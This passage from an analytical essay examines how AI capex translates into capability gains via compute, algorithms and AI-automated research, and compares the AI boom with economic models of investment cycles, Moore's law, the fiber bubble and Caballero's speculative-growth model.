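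Growth since 2024 has been about 2.2 times the old rate. If that boost is permanent and has nothing to do with compute, Whitfill and colleagues' formula overstates the effect of a slowdown in compute growth. Halving compute growth would then halve only the original growth, reducing the total from 2.2 to 1.7 times the old rate, a fall of 23% instead of 50%.

Some of the acceleration may come from how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7's was 60, so models crossed this easier range in the same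 years that growth seemed to speed up. The finding is also a problem for the theory, because ε is unlikely to be constant if equal multiples of task length don't bring equal increases in difficulty.

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, was released two and a half months earlier and had a time horizon of about 5.3 hours. The old trend would predict about 7 hours for Opus 4.6 and the faster trend nearly 10, and the interval includes both.

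Growth rates seem more reliable than individual time horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3. METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes public models' abilities in AI research as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

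Work inside AI labs is a harder test of AI than benchmarks are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated ones between June and October 2026. The link from spending to progress depends on growth, so a constant gap would not affect it, but the slower internal growth means benchmarks may overstate how much useful ability extra compute adds.

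### How much comes from better algorithms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the strongest reason to think chips matter less than the spending suggests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

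In the first equation, with ε at 0.454, a doubling time of seven months requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, algorithmic improvements have to account for the remaining factor of 3.4. If it only doubles, they have to account for a factor of 6.8. Whitfill and colleagues calculated a factor of about 3.5 using public estimates of training compute. If those estimates overstate growth as well as size, the true factor is higher.

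| Source | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times (95% interval: about 2 to 37) | Time horizons, including training after the main run |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6 times | Many benchmarks combined on a single scale |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | The cost of matching an existing capability, 2023–2025 |

The middle estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025). The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. Progress measured this way can look very fast if the first model to reach a level used compute wastefully, so the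 estimate is a weaker measure of how fast the frontier moves.

Even if Kaplan is right about where the gains came from, labs may need growing amounts of compute to get them. If a lab triples its experimental compute and keeps its training runs the same size, all of its progress comes from better algorithms. But according to Whitfill and colleagues' second equation, the lab would have found fewer of those improvements without the extra compute. Most R&D compute goes to experiments, and Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

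Some algorithmic gains also depend on the size of the training run. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a larger advantage over the older LSTM design in larger models. Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* to show how this affects measurement. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 the next. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have improved 3.3 times. If the company had tested the new algorithms at the old scale, it might have found a gain of only 2.5 times. The company would credit the full 3.3 times to algorithms, even though part of it came from the larger run.

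Kaplan's evidence undermines Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that C and E rise together. If training runs grow much more slowly than experiments, extra R&D compute helps less than a multiplier of 0.89 would imply. If all the extra compute goes to experiments, the multiplier is 0.454 × 0.95 = 0.43.

### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude the possibility that AI systems do enough research to speed up progress without more chips. The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, in which better AI finds better algorithms, which produce still better AI, and progress accelerates while the number of chips stays the same. To estimate whether this could happen, Davidson divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Each improvement leads to a larger one if this ratio is above 1, while diminishing returns slow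 progress if it is below 1. Estimates based on past data may be too high because training compute was growing at the time, but Davidson thinks the error is probably small.

The version of the second equation that includes labor allows a rough check. Suppose AI does all the research, and better algorithms let the same chips do proportionally more of it. With two-thirds of the weight on labor, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of 0.67 × 0.95 = 0.64%. Each improvement is smaller than the one before, so the process fades without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues reached a similar result with a different measure, finding that AI's recent effect on research productivity was 9 ÷ 15 = 0.6 of what self-sustaining acceleration would require.

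In this example, AI labor also makes additional chips more valuable. Each 1% of extra compute improves algorithms by 0.95% at first and by 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.64) ≈ 2.6% once the feedback is fully counted. Adding the direct effect of larger training runs gives a multiplier of 0.454 × 3.6 ≈ 1.6, almost twice the earlier 0.89. The calculation assumes that AI researchers can completely replace human ones and that a shortage of experiments holds them back no more than it did people. Both assumptions are doubtful, so 1.6 is best treated as a high case.

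AI is already doing some of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though code is a poor measure of research progress. Anthropic expects full automation only "given enough compute". In November, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can't check much of the basis for that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

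The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. He notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to help much with research, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If AI labor caused the second acceleration, one would expect it to come on top of the first. But each lab sped up only once, so Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. In that case, AI labor has contributed less so far than one might infer from METR's figure, and the high case is further off.

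### Research compute and customer compute

Only some of the money goes to research. The leading labs probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute, and if they all devote about half of their compute to R&D, as OpenAI does, less than a quarter of the world's total goes to frontier R&D.

The link between spending and research compute depends on whether new chips go to research in the same proportion as old ones, so a small research share doesn't by itself make the link weak. Suppose 20 out of every 100 units of compute go to frontier R&D, and the boom adds 10 more units. If labs use 2 of the new units for research, R&D compute rises by 10%, the same as total compute. If they use only 1, it rises by 5%, or 0.5% for each 1% increase in total compute. Rising chip prices weaken the link further because each dollar buys less compute.

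Labs can also move compute between research and serving customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that labs publish audited figures for how they use their compute. In their invented example, a lab uses 64% for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Such a cap wouldn't change how many chips labs have, so total capex is an unreliable guide to research effort, at least over a year or two.

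Compute used to serve customers also contributes to research. It brings in revenue that pays for later experiments, and some customer conversations become training data. When a lab's own researchers use AI agents, the chips running those agents are being used for research, even though the work looks much the same as serving a customer.

### Longer waits for larger builds

Spending also takes longer to have an effect as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year between planning a project and putting the resulting model to use.

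| What the lab needs | Its investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

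When projects take longer, compute grows more slowly, because investors want to see results before they commit to the next step. If a project takes three years instead of one, they have to wait two more years to learn whether it paid off. OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expects the longer waits to delay this to about 2035.

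The slowdown hasn't appeared in total spending so far, since the four largest hyperscalers are on course to roughly double their capex in 2026. Builders can also move much faster than usual, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Projects of that size typically took one to two years. Investors might also commit sooner if they could predict the returns better. But money can't remove every delay, and much of the spending planned for 2026 will affect research only in 2027 or later.

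GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, calculates how much the economy invests in AI, whereas Whitfill and colleagues take the path of compute from OpenAI's forecasts. In GATE, investment buys compute and better algorithms, these let AI take over more kinds of work, and the extra output can pay for further investment. This makes GATE useful for studying how the benefits of AI might justify a boom, which a fixed spending forecast can't show.

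In Epoch AI's GATE model, the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result that Epoch AI calls dubious. At $44 billion per gigawatt, that money would pay for about 570 gigawatts of data centers, 300 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The returns are far too uncertain for investors to risk that much at once, and GATE doesn't model sequential steps in much detail, such as building a factory before making chips in it. The model is better suited to showing how investment and progress feed each other than to predicting how quickly that happens.

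### A range for the link

The estimates from Whitfill and colleagues' equations give a different multiplier for each way a lab might use extra compute.

| What grows by 1% | Calculation | Increase in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 0.454 × 0.95 × 0.33 | 0.14% |
| Experiments and research staff | 0.454 × 0.95 | 0.43% |
| Experiments and training runs | 0.454 × (1 + 0.95 × 0.33) | 0.60% |
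| Experiments, training runs and staff | 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) | 0.89% |
| Compute for all purposes, with AI doing all the research | 0.454 × (1 + 2.6) | 1.6% |

The two middle cases, 0.43 and 0.60, seem the most realistic for research that still depends on people. Labs hire more staff as they grow, but OpenAI's staff has grown more slowly than its compute, and Kaplan's figures suggest that training runs have not kept pace with compute either. In these two cases, a lasting 1% increase in capex lengthens the time horizon by roughly 0.2% to 0.6% if it raises R&D compute by 0.5% to 1%. Across all the cases with human researchers, the range is about 0.1% to 0.9%.

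The example in the first section used 0.5 for this link, which is toward the upper end of the likely range. Across that range, with 0.8 for the link from optimism to spending and 0.5 for the link from progress back to optimism, a 10% rise in optimism would grow to between 10.9% and 13.2%. If AI did all the research, the rise could grow to about 28%. Whether AI labor replaces human researchers therefore affects the strength of the loop more than any other uncertainty in this link.

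These percentages apply to a one-time increase in the level of spending. If capex were twice as high as it would otherwise have been, and stayed that way, the time horizon would gain 0.2 to 0.6 of a doubling. At seven months per doubling, each milestone would arrive about one to four months sooner. A boom that keeps raising the growth rate of compute would have a larger effect, because the gain would increase every year.

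Labs could narrow the range by publishing three figures for each year: the compute used for experiments, the compute used for training, and the performance of their new algorithms at the previous year's scale. Davidson has asked for data on the third. Better still, a lab could give randomly chosen research teams twice the usual compute for six months and compare their efficiency gains with those of other teams. If doubling the compute made the teams' algorithms improve only slightly faster, most algorithmic progress would be due to researchers, human or AI, and the true value would lie near the bottom of the range.

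## Identifying what kind of boom it is

Estimates of the three links show how strongly optimism reinforces itself, but not whether the investment will turn out to be a mistake. That depends on why companies are investing. Economists explain investment booms with three main families of models. In news models, companies act on real but uncertain information about future technology. In coordination models, an investment pays off only if other companies invest too, so the outcome depends on what companies expect each other to do. In extrapolation models, companies expect recent profits to continue and overlook how much their rivals are building.

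The families differ on whether optimism can be self-fulfilling. In a pure news boom, investors' forecasts about the technology are right or wrong regardless of what they do. In a coordination boom, believing the forecast can make it true. Extrapolation strengthens a boom while new capacity is under construction, then undermines it once the capacity arrives and prices fall.

### News about future technology

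Suppose companies learn that a new technology will probably make them more productive in a year. The equipment to use it takes time to build, so they start building it now. If the technology doesn't arrive, they own too much equipment and stop buying. The economist Arthur Pigou explained booms and recessions this way in the 1920s.

This is surprisingly hard to reproduce in standard economic models. *An Exploration into Pigou's Theory of Cycles* (Beaudry and Portier, 2003) simulates news of a future 1% rise in productivity in several such models. In the simplest one, people who learn they will be richer consume more and work less, so investment falls and the good news causes a recession. In other versions investment rises but consumption falls, whereas in real booms both rise.

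Beaudry and Portier solved the problem by giving their model a separate construction industry, which can expand without taking anything away from consumers. They also made infrastructure a strong complement to other goods, so new products are of little use until the infrastructure is ready. Good news then raises construction, employment and the price of infrastructure before the technology has changed. If the improvement doesn't come, the price drops, construction collapses and the economy goes into recession, even though technology never got worse.

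The model was fitted to US data from 1959 to 1997. In the best fit, a signal about technology arrives a year ahead. It is accurate 82% of the time and random otherwise. Technology improves in 29% of half-years, so progress follows a good signal with a probability of 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.29 = 87%. The 82% is a rough estimate, with a standard error of 31 percentage points. The simulated economy shrank in 14% of half-years, by 0.95% on average, while the real one shrank in 19.5% of them, by 1.1%. News can therefore produce recessions of about the right size, though this doesn't prove that it caused the real ones.

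Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center whenever it gets a good signal. The data center is worth $12 billion if the signal was right and $6 billion if it was wrong. If good signals are right 87% of the time, the data center's expected value is 0.87 × 12 + 0.13 × 6 = $11.2 billion. The company earns 12% on average but loses 40% about one time in eight. So a bust doesn't prove that investors were foolish. Beaudry and Portier even regard occasional recessions as a sign that an economy has good information, because people invest heavily only on signals they have reason to trust.

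A news boom should show up first in share prices. Beaudry and Portier's *Stock Prices, News, and Economic Fluctuations* identified a type of shock that fits this pattern and raises consumption, investment and hours worked a few years before productivity grows. They suggest that the shock represents news about technology, though other interpretations are possible. Investors' mistakes in a news boom should also be hard to predict, because rational investors would already have corrected any error they could foresee.

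Investors may also treat each other's spending as evidence about a technology. In a model by Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), investors have only partial information about a new technology and watch what others do. If their early information is too optimistic, many of them invest, and each mistakes the others' investment for evidence that the technology is good. Optimism and investment then increase each other until the boom peaks. Everyone in the model reasons correctly from what they know, but they count the same early mistake again each time someone acts on it. Hyperscalers may read each other's budgets this way, which is another reason not to treat those budgets as independent judgments.

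### Coordination between companies

A data center is useless without chips, and a new chip factory loses money without customers. Suppose a cloud company is deciding whether to build data centers while a chip maker decides whether to expand. The table shows invented profits in billions of dollars, with the cloud company's profit listed first.

| | Chip maker expands | Chip maker waits |
|---|---|---|
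| Cloud company builds | 4, 4 | −2, 0 |
| Cloud company waits | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If each expects the other to invest, both invest and both are right. If each expects the other to wait, both wait and are also right. The technology is the same in both cases. For either company, investing pays if 4p − 2(1 − p) is above zero, where p is the chance that the other invests, so it needs to put that chance above one-third. (In contest models, by contrast, a rival's investment lowers a company's return.)

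Shleifer (1986) applied this idea to whole economies in *Implementation Cycles*. Companies in different industries make inventions at different times but launch them together, when demand is high, and demand is high because they launch together. Imitators soon copy each invention, so companies want to earn their brief profits during a boom. Several cycles of different lengths can be self-fulfilling, and the most profitable one is not necessarily the best for the economy.

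Scaramozzino and Vulkan (1999) restate the condition for this in *Noisy Implementation Cycles and the Informational Role of Policy*. If all the others wait until period T, a company with an invention in period 1 should also wait if

ρ^(T − 1) × (1 − s)^(γ − 1) > 1.

Here s is the share of income in the boom that goes to innovators as profit, ρ is the weight people give to the next period compared with this one, and γ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. Expectations can delay a launch only if the boom is large enough. For example, suppose the boom comes in the second period, with ρ = 0.95 and γ = 0.5. If s is 20%, the left side is 0.95 × 0.8^(−0.5) = 1.06, so waiting is worth 6% more than launching at once. If s is 5%, the left side is 0.97, so waiting is worth less than launching at once.

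Expectations also matter less when companies adjust slowly. In *History vs. Expectations*, Krugman (1989) studied workers choosing between two industries. In one of them, each worker produces more when more people work there. If workers respond only to current pay, the industry that starts out ahead wins, so history decides the outcome. Expectations can decide it only if

r² < 4 × β × γ,

where r is the interest rate, β is how much extra workers raise each other's productivity, and γ is now the speed at which workers can move. In Krugman's numerical example, β is 1 and r is 0.1, so expectations have no role unless γ is above 0.0025. Solving his equations with γ at 0.01 shows that either outcome is possible if the industry starts with between 35% and 65% of the workers. Outside that range, history still decides.

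For expectations to matter in AI under the same condition, β × γ has to be more than twice as large as in Krugman's example, because the 15% required return that Wachter and Wachter use makes r² 0.0225 instead of 0.01. The condition also suggests that expectations should have more influence over data centers than over new advanced chip factories, because the factories take years longer to build.

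Scaramozzino and Vulkan found a more basic weakness in these models, which is that they require every company to know what all the others believe. Suppose instead that each company has a slightly different estimate of how fast technology is improving. A company near the dividing line between waiting and launching can't tell whether another company's estimate is higher or lower than its own, so it sees at most an even chance that half of the others will wait. In Shleifer's model, waiting pays only if more than half of them do. Companies therefore launch immediately, and the longer cycles disappear.

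By this reasoning, a company invests only if its break-even probability is below 50%. In the payoff table that probability is 33%, so both companies invest. If a company that invested alone lost $6 billion instead of $2 billion, the break-even probability would be 60% and both companies would wait, even though each would gain $4 billion if they both invested.

A credible public announcement can solve this problem because every company knows that the others have heard it too. In a coordination boom, statements about future plans should therefore affect investment even when they contain no news about the technology. We should also see companies whose products depend on each other expand at the same time.

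Uncertainty can also discourage waiting. *Implementation Cycles in the New Economy* applies an extension of Shleifer's model to the US boom of the 1990s. Companies were unsure how fast the economy would grow in the long run, and the model implies that this uncertainty led them to introduce innovations sooner because delay was riskier.

### Extrapolating profits and overlooking rivals

Shipping is a good industry for studying overbuilding because owners trade used ships, which makes ship values easy to follow. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2015) examined dry bulk ships, which carry cargo such as coal, iron ore and grain. They found that when ships were earning a lot, used ships were expensive and owners invested heavily in new ones, but returns afterwards were low.

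Greenwood and Hanson attribute this to two errors. Shipowners expect a rise in demand to last longer than it does, and they partly ignore the new ships their competitors will order in response. An invented example shows how the errors combine. Many small owners have 100 ships between them, and the weekly rent per ship, in thousands of dollars, is the level of demand minus the number of ships. Demand starts at 180, so the rent is 80, which just covers costs. Demand then jumps to 200 and the rent to 100, but half of the increase in demand will fade by the time new ships arrive.

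| Owners' mistake | New ships | Rent after delivery | Weekly profit per ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| They expect all of the new demand to last | 20 | 70 | −10 |
| They notice only half of the new orders | 20 | 70 | −10 |
| Both | 40 | 50 | −30 |

Each error doubles the number of new ships, and together they quadruple it. Greenwood and Hanson's estimates likewise suggest that modest errors in expectations can cause large swings in prices and investment.

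High profits that predict poor returns are a sign of extrapolation. The yearly return on a ship is its earnings plus the change in its value, divided by the purchase price. A ship that costs $50 million in a boom, earns $8 million and is worth $32 million a year later returns (8 − 18) ÷ 50 = −20%. In a pure news boom, some buyers would suffer such losses, but the high earnings would not have predicted them. Investors who accept lower returns in good times could cause a milder version of the pattern, so the size of the losses helps tell the two explanations apart.

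Similar errors appear outside shipping. *Biased Beliefs, Asset Prices, and Investment* finds that a model in which managers are overconfident and extrapolate trends closely matches data on companies' share returns and investment, while versions without these biases do not. Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer also found, in their survey of finance chiefs, that past earnings could predict forecast errors. However, a shipowner with many small competitors can easily miss some of their orders, whereas the five hyperscalers publish their spending plans and should find it harder to overlook each other.

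### Moore's law and the chip roadmaps

Moore's law is the best-known example of an industry that organized itself around a forecast. In 1965, Gordon Moore of the chip maker Fairchild noticed from four data points that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year, and he predicted that this would continue. Ten years later, he changed the prediction to a doubling every two years.

Each new generation of chips needs new materials, chemicals and machines from many companies at about the same time. If five suppliers each have an 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all five will be ready is only 0.8^5 = 33%. If a shared schedule raises each supplier's chance to 95%, the chance for all five rises to 77%.

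Intel, which Moore later co-founded, had this problem. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) describes how Intel could keep up with Moore's law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and helped establish roadmaps based on it. Semiconductor Digest reports that the US industry association developed its first national roadmap in 1994, extending existing trends to 2010, and that the roadmap became international in 1999.

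The roadmaps turned a general forecast into specific tasks. The National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps* describes planning workshops for a generation of chips with features half a micrometer wide. Participants called for a 100-fold improvement in defect density. They also foresaw that chips with more than two layers of metal wiring would need flatter insulation between the layers, which led SEMATECH, the industry's research consortium, to focus on a polishing technique to flatten it.

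Moore came to believe that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in Bits&Chips). The National Research Council's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009) shows that progress accelerated across the chip industry in the late 1990s, especially in memory chips and microprocessors. The timing roughly fits an effect of the roadmaps, but it is weak evidence for one because demand for computers was also growing quickly in those years.

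Mollick (2006) questions the reputation of Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people kept revising the law to fit what the industry had done. Depending on the version, the number of components doubles every year, which multiplies it by about 1,000 over ten years, every 18 months, which multiplies it by 100, or every two years, which multiplies it by 32. A law with such different versions would be a poor guide for suppliers, but each edition of the industry's roadmap set specific targets that they could plan around, even if the next edition changed them.

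A stronger objection is that physics and demand would have produced much of the progress anyway. Making a transistor 30% shorter and narrower halves its area, so chip makers had good reason to shrink transistors even without Moore's prediction. The economist Kenneth Flamm describes how a fast-growing computer market drove the development of chip manufacturing, although he also thinks the prediction became a way to coordinate technology. The decline in chip prices later slowed, even though people had believed in Moore's law for decades. The roadmaps probably helped suppliers reach each step together and therefore sooner, but only when the next step was physically possible and customers would pay for it.

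### The fiber boom

The companies that built fiber-optic networks in the late 1990s also shared a forecast, but theirs was false. They relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. *The Capex Cycle* (2026) traces the claim to one telecom carrier's marketing. Industry and government reports repeated it until people took it as fact. When the researcher Andrew Odlyzko measured the traffic, he found it was growing by 70% to 150% a year, or roughly doubling.

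| Growth in traffic after... | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 158 times | 4 times |
| 3 years | 2,000 times | 8 times |

In constant dollars, US investment in communications equipment rose from about $62 billion in 1996 to more than $135 billion in 2000. Telecom companies issued about 15% of American high-yield bonds in 1997 and close to half by 2000. Equipment makers also lent their customers money to buy equipment, which made demand look stronger than it was. Lucent committed about $8.1 billion to these loans, Nortel $3.1 billion and Cisco $2.4 billion.

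By the early 2000s, companies had laid more than 80 million miles of fiber in the United States. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) cites estimates that 85% to 95% of it was unused at the peak. The price of long-distance capacity fell by about 90% on some measures. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and WorldCom had also hidden billions of dollars of costs through accounting fraud.

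The boom had elements of more than one family. The traffic claim looked like news to investors. But carriers could have checked it against the traffic on their own networks, so it was a poor reason to keep building for years. Overlooking rivals may have made the overbuilding worse, since new carriers borrowed based on business plans rather than customers. If ten carriers each build enough for 20% of the market, together they have twice the capacity they need, even if the traffic forecast is right.

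Goswami reports that the market took about a decade to absorb the fiber, and that the cheap capacity helped consumer internet services, online shopping and cloud computing to grow. If 5% to 15% of the fiber was in use, traffic that doubled every year should have filled the rest in only about three to four years. Better optical equipment presumably let each working fiber carry more data, so the rest stayed unused for longer. More efficient chips and algorithms could prolong an AI glut in the same way.

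Fiber cables stay useful for decades, so they could sit unused until demand grew, but companies replace leading AI chips every two or three years. So what companies build partly determines whether an overvalued boom can still leave lasting capital, as it does in Ricardo Caballero's model.

A forecast can become self-fulfilling only if acting on it helps make it true. Suppliers that believed in Moore's law developed the tools that made the next generation of chips possible, while carriers that believed the 100-day traffic claim laid more cable, which did not by itself give people more to do online. Forecasts of AI capability are somewhat closer to Moore's law, since compute is an input to research, but forecasts of AI revenue are closer to the traffic claim because customers still have to want the product.

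### Signs in the AI boom

The families differ most clearly in what happens before investment rises and in the returns afterwards.

| Sign | News | Coordination | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes before the investment | Evidence about technology and a rise in share prices | Public plans or a shared forecast | High profits |
| How others' investment affects a company's return | Little effect | Raises it | Lowers it more than the company expects |
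| Average return on capital bought during the boom | Normal | High if others invest, low if they don't | Low |
| Mistakes in company forecasts | Hard to predict | Mainly about what others will do | Predictable from recent profits |
| What ends the boom | Bad news about the technology | Doubts about whether others will keep investing | New capacity arrives and prices fall |

In *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, Krugman (1996) wrote that it is very hard to tell a crisis that need not have happened from one that reasonable worries made inevitable. Investment booms pose the same problem, because a reasonable investor and a careless one may buy the same data center.

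The start of the AI boom fits the news models best. Goswami estimates that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta invested about $560 billion in AI infrastructure over 2024 and 2025, against about $35 billion of AI revenue. The companies hadn't yet made large AI profits, so they can't have been extrapolating from them. They did have evidence that AI models were improving, and share price movements around model releases show that investors have responded to similar evidence.

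The supply chain shows clear signs of coordination. In 2025, OpenAI announced about $1 trillion of infrastructure commitments while bringing in roughly $20 billion a year. Announcements on that scale could persuade suppliers to expand before the customers exist. Some deals also give both sides a reason to follow through. The chip maker AMD, for example, granted OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as part of a deal to deploy AMD's chips. In the payoff table, such a deal would make each side less afraid of investing alone. Circular financing like this can help companies coordinate, but it can also make demand look stronger than it is, and analysts can't tell from a supplier's sales figures which effect is larger.

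The signs of extrapolation have grown stronger in 2026. Google's cloud revenue and Alphabet's capex have both more than doubled within a year, so spending now rises alongside good results. People also seem to underestimate how much is being built. According to a Goldman Sachs analysis cited by Goswami, analysts began both 2024 and 2025 expecting hyperscaler capex to grow by about 20%, and it grew by more than 50% each time. Over two years, 20% growth multiplies spending by 1.44 and 50% growth multiplies it by 2.25, so a company that relied on the lower rate would have expected about a third less spending than took place. The hyperscalers may know more about each other's plans than analysts do, so this is only indirect evidence that the companies made the same mistake.

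Full data centers don't rule out extrapolation. Goswami notes that less than 1% of rentable data center space in Northern Virginia, the largest US market, was vacant in 2024. In the shipping example, ships were also scarce and profitable just before too many new ones arrived. Some of the capacity now under construction is for AI agents and other uses that Goswami thinks have not yet reached the necessary scale. Many companies outside the cloud industry use well under half the capacity of the AI chips they already own.

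Falling chip rents are hard to interpret too. *The Capex Cycle* cites estimates that the rent for an earlier generation of leading chips has fallen by about 70% since 2023, and attributes the fall to both newer hardware and added supply. Better hardware would lower the rent on old chips even without overbuilding. To estimate how much added supply contributed, one would have to compare the actual fall with the fall expected from the newer chips' lower cost per computation.

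News and coordination explain the AI boom up to 2025 reasonably well, without assuming that investors made large errors. The case for extrapolation depends more on the spending since then. The best test would be to repeat Greenwood and Hanson's analysis with chips. Researchers could add the rent from each batch of chips to its resale value, subtract running costs, and compare the result with the purchase price. If batches bought after very profitable quarters consistently did worse than others, buyers were probably extrapolating. Because servers take almost three years to break even, the results for chips bought in late 2026 won't be clear until about 2029.

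## Testing whether an overvalued boom can leave lasting capital

When investors have paid too much for AI companies, the data centers they financed remain after share prices fall. But the equipment wears out, and owners replace it only if it earns enough at normal prices. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero (2026) models how a temporary overvaluation can pay for so much new capital that the economy settles into a richer state and stays there after prices come down. He opens with Keynes's 1931 remark that the construction of 1925–1929 had greatly enriched the world even though some of it was ill-judged.

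Caballero has revised the paper several times since December 2025, and in June 2026 he changed what drives the boom. The July 2026 version keeps the June mechanism and adds formulas for the main thresholds. The numbers below come from that version's illustrative example or from putting the example's values into the formulas.

### AI workers, wealthy savers and Tobin's q

The first part of the model is AI capital that does workers' tasks. Output depends on ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and on effective labor, which counts people and AI together:

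output = A × (ordinary capital)^α × (effective labor)^(1 − α)

A is the general level of productivity, and α is 1/3. The human workforce counts as 1, and each unit of AI capital adds γ, which is 0.42. Normally, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because the same number of workers has to run more machines. AI capital prevents this for a while because it also adds to the workforce. In the example, companies put two-thirds of each additional dollar into AI and one-third into ordinary capital, and the yearly return per dollar of capital stays the same. The return starts falling again once AI reaches a limit set by data, power or how much AI organizations can absorb.

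The second part is wealthy owners. Workers in the model spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital save and value wealth for its own sake. The richer they are, the lower the return they will accept. When wealth is steady,

interest rate = ρ ÷ (1 + θ × wealth).

Here ρ, the owners' impatience, is 7%, and θ, how much they like holding wealth, is 1. Raising wealth from 1.30 to 1.74 lowers the interest rate from 3.0% to 2.6%. AI strengthens this effect because it moves income from workers, who save nothing, to owners.

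Caballero took the idea from *Speculative Growth*, a 2006 paper he wrote with Emmanuel Farhi and Mohamad Hammour. In that paper, growing wealth raises the saving rate, which lowers interest rates, and low interest rates justify the high asset prices that started the boom. An economy can sustain a large capital stock only if interest rates are low. Each unit of capital earns less when there is more of it, so investors will hold it all only if they require a lower return.

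The third part connects prices to construction through Tobin's q, or market value divided by replacement cost:

yearly growth of capital = ψ × ln(q) − δ.

Depreciation, δ, is 5% a year, and ψ, which sets how strongly investment responds to prices, is 0.4. Investment exactly replaces the capital that wears out when q is 1.13, and capital grows by 0.9% a year when q is 1.16.

### Three steady states

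The economy is in a steady state when capital earns exactly what its owners require to hold it at a constant price. The required amount is q × (δ + interest rate), with q at 1.13.

| Total capital | Yearly payout per $100 of capital | Payout that owners need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | $10.00 | $9.38 | Capital grows |
| 1.15 | $9.11 | $9.11 | Low steady state |
| 1.19 | $8.90 | $9.04 | Capital shrinks |
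| 1.28 | $8.90 | $8.90 | Middle steady state |
| 1.44 | $8.90 | $8.68 | Capital grows |
| 1.53 | $8.56 | $8.56 | High steady state |
| 1.70 | $8.03 | $8.38 | Capital shrinks |

Companies start using AI when capital reaches 1.19. From there to 1.44, the payout stays at $8.90 while the payout owners need keeps falling as they get richer, and the two cross at 1.28. Above 1.44, AI has reached its limit and the payout falls again, crossing the payout owners need for the last time at 1.53.

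The middle state is a threshold below which the economy falls back to the low state and above which it grows toward the high one. Compared with the low state, the high state has a third more capital, 11% more output and 3.5% higher wages, although workers' share of output falls from 67% to 62%.

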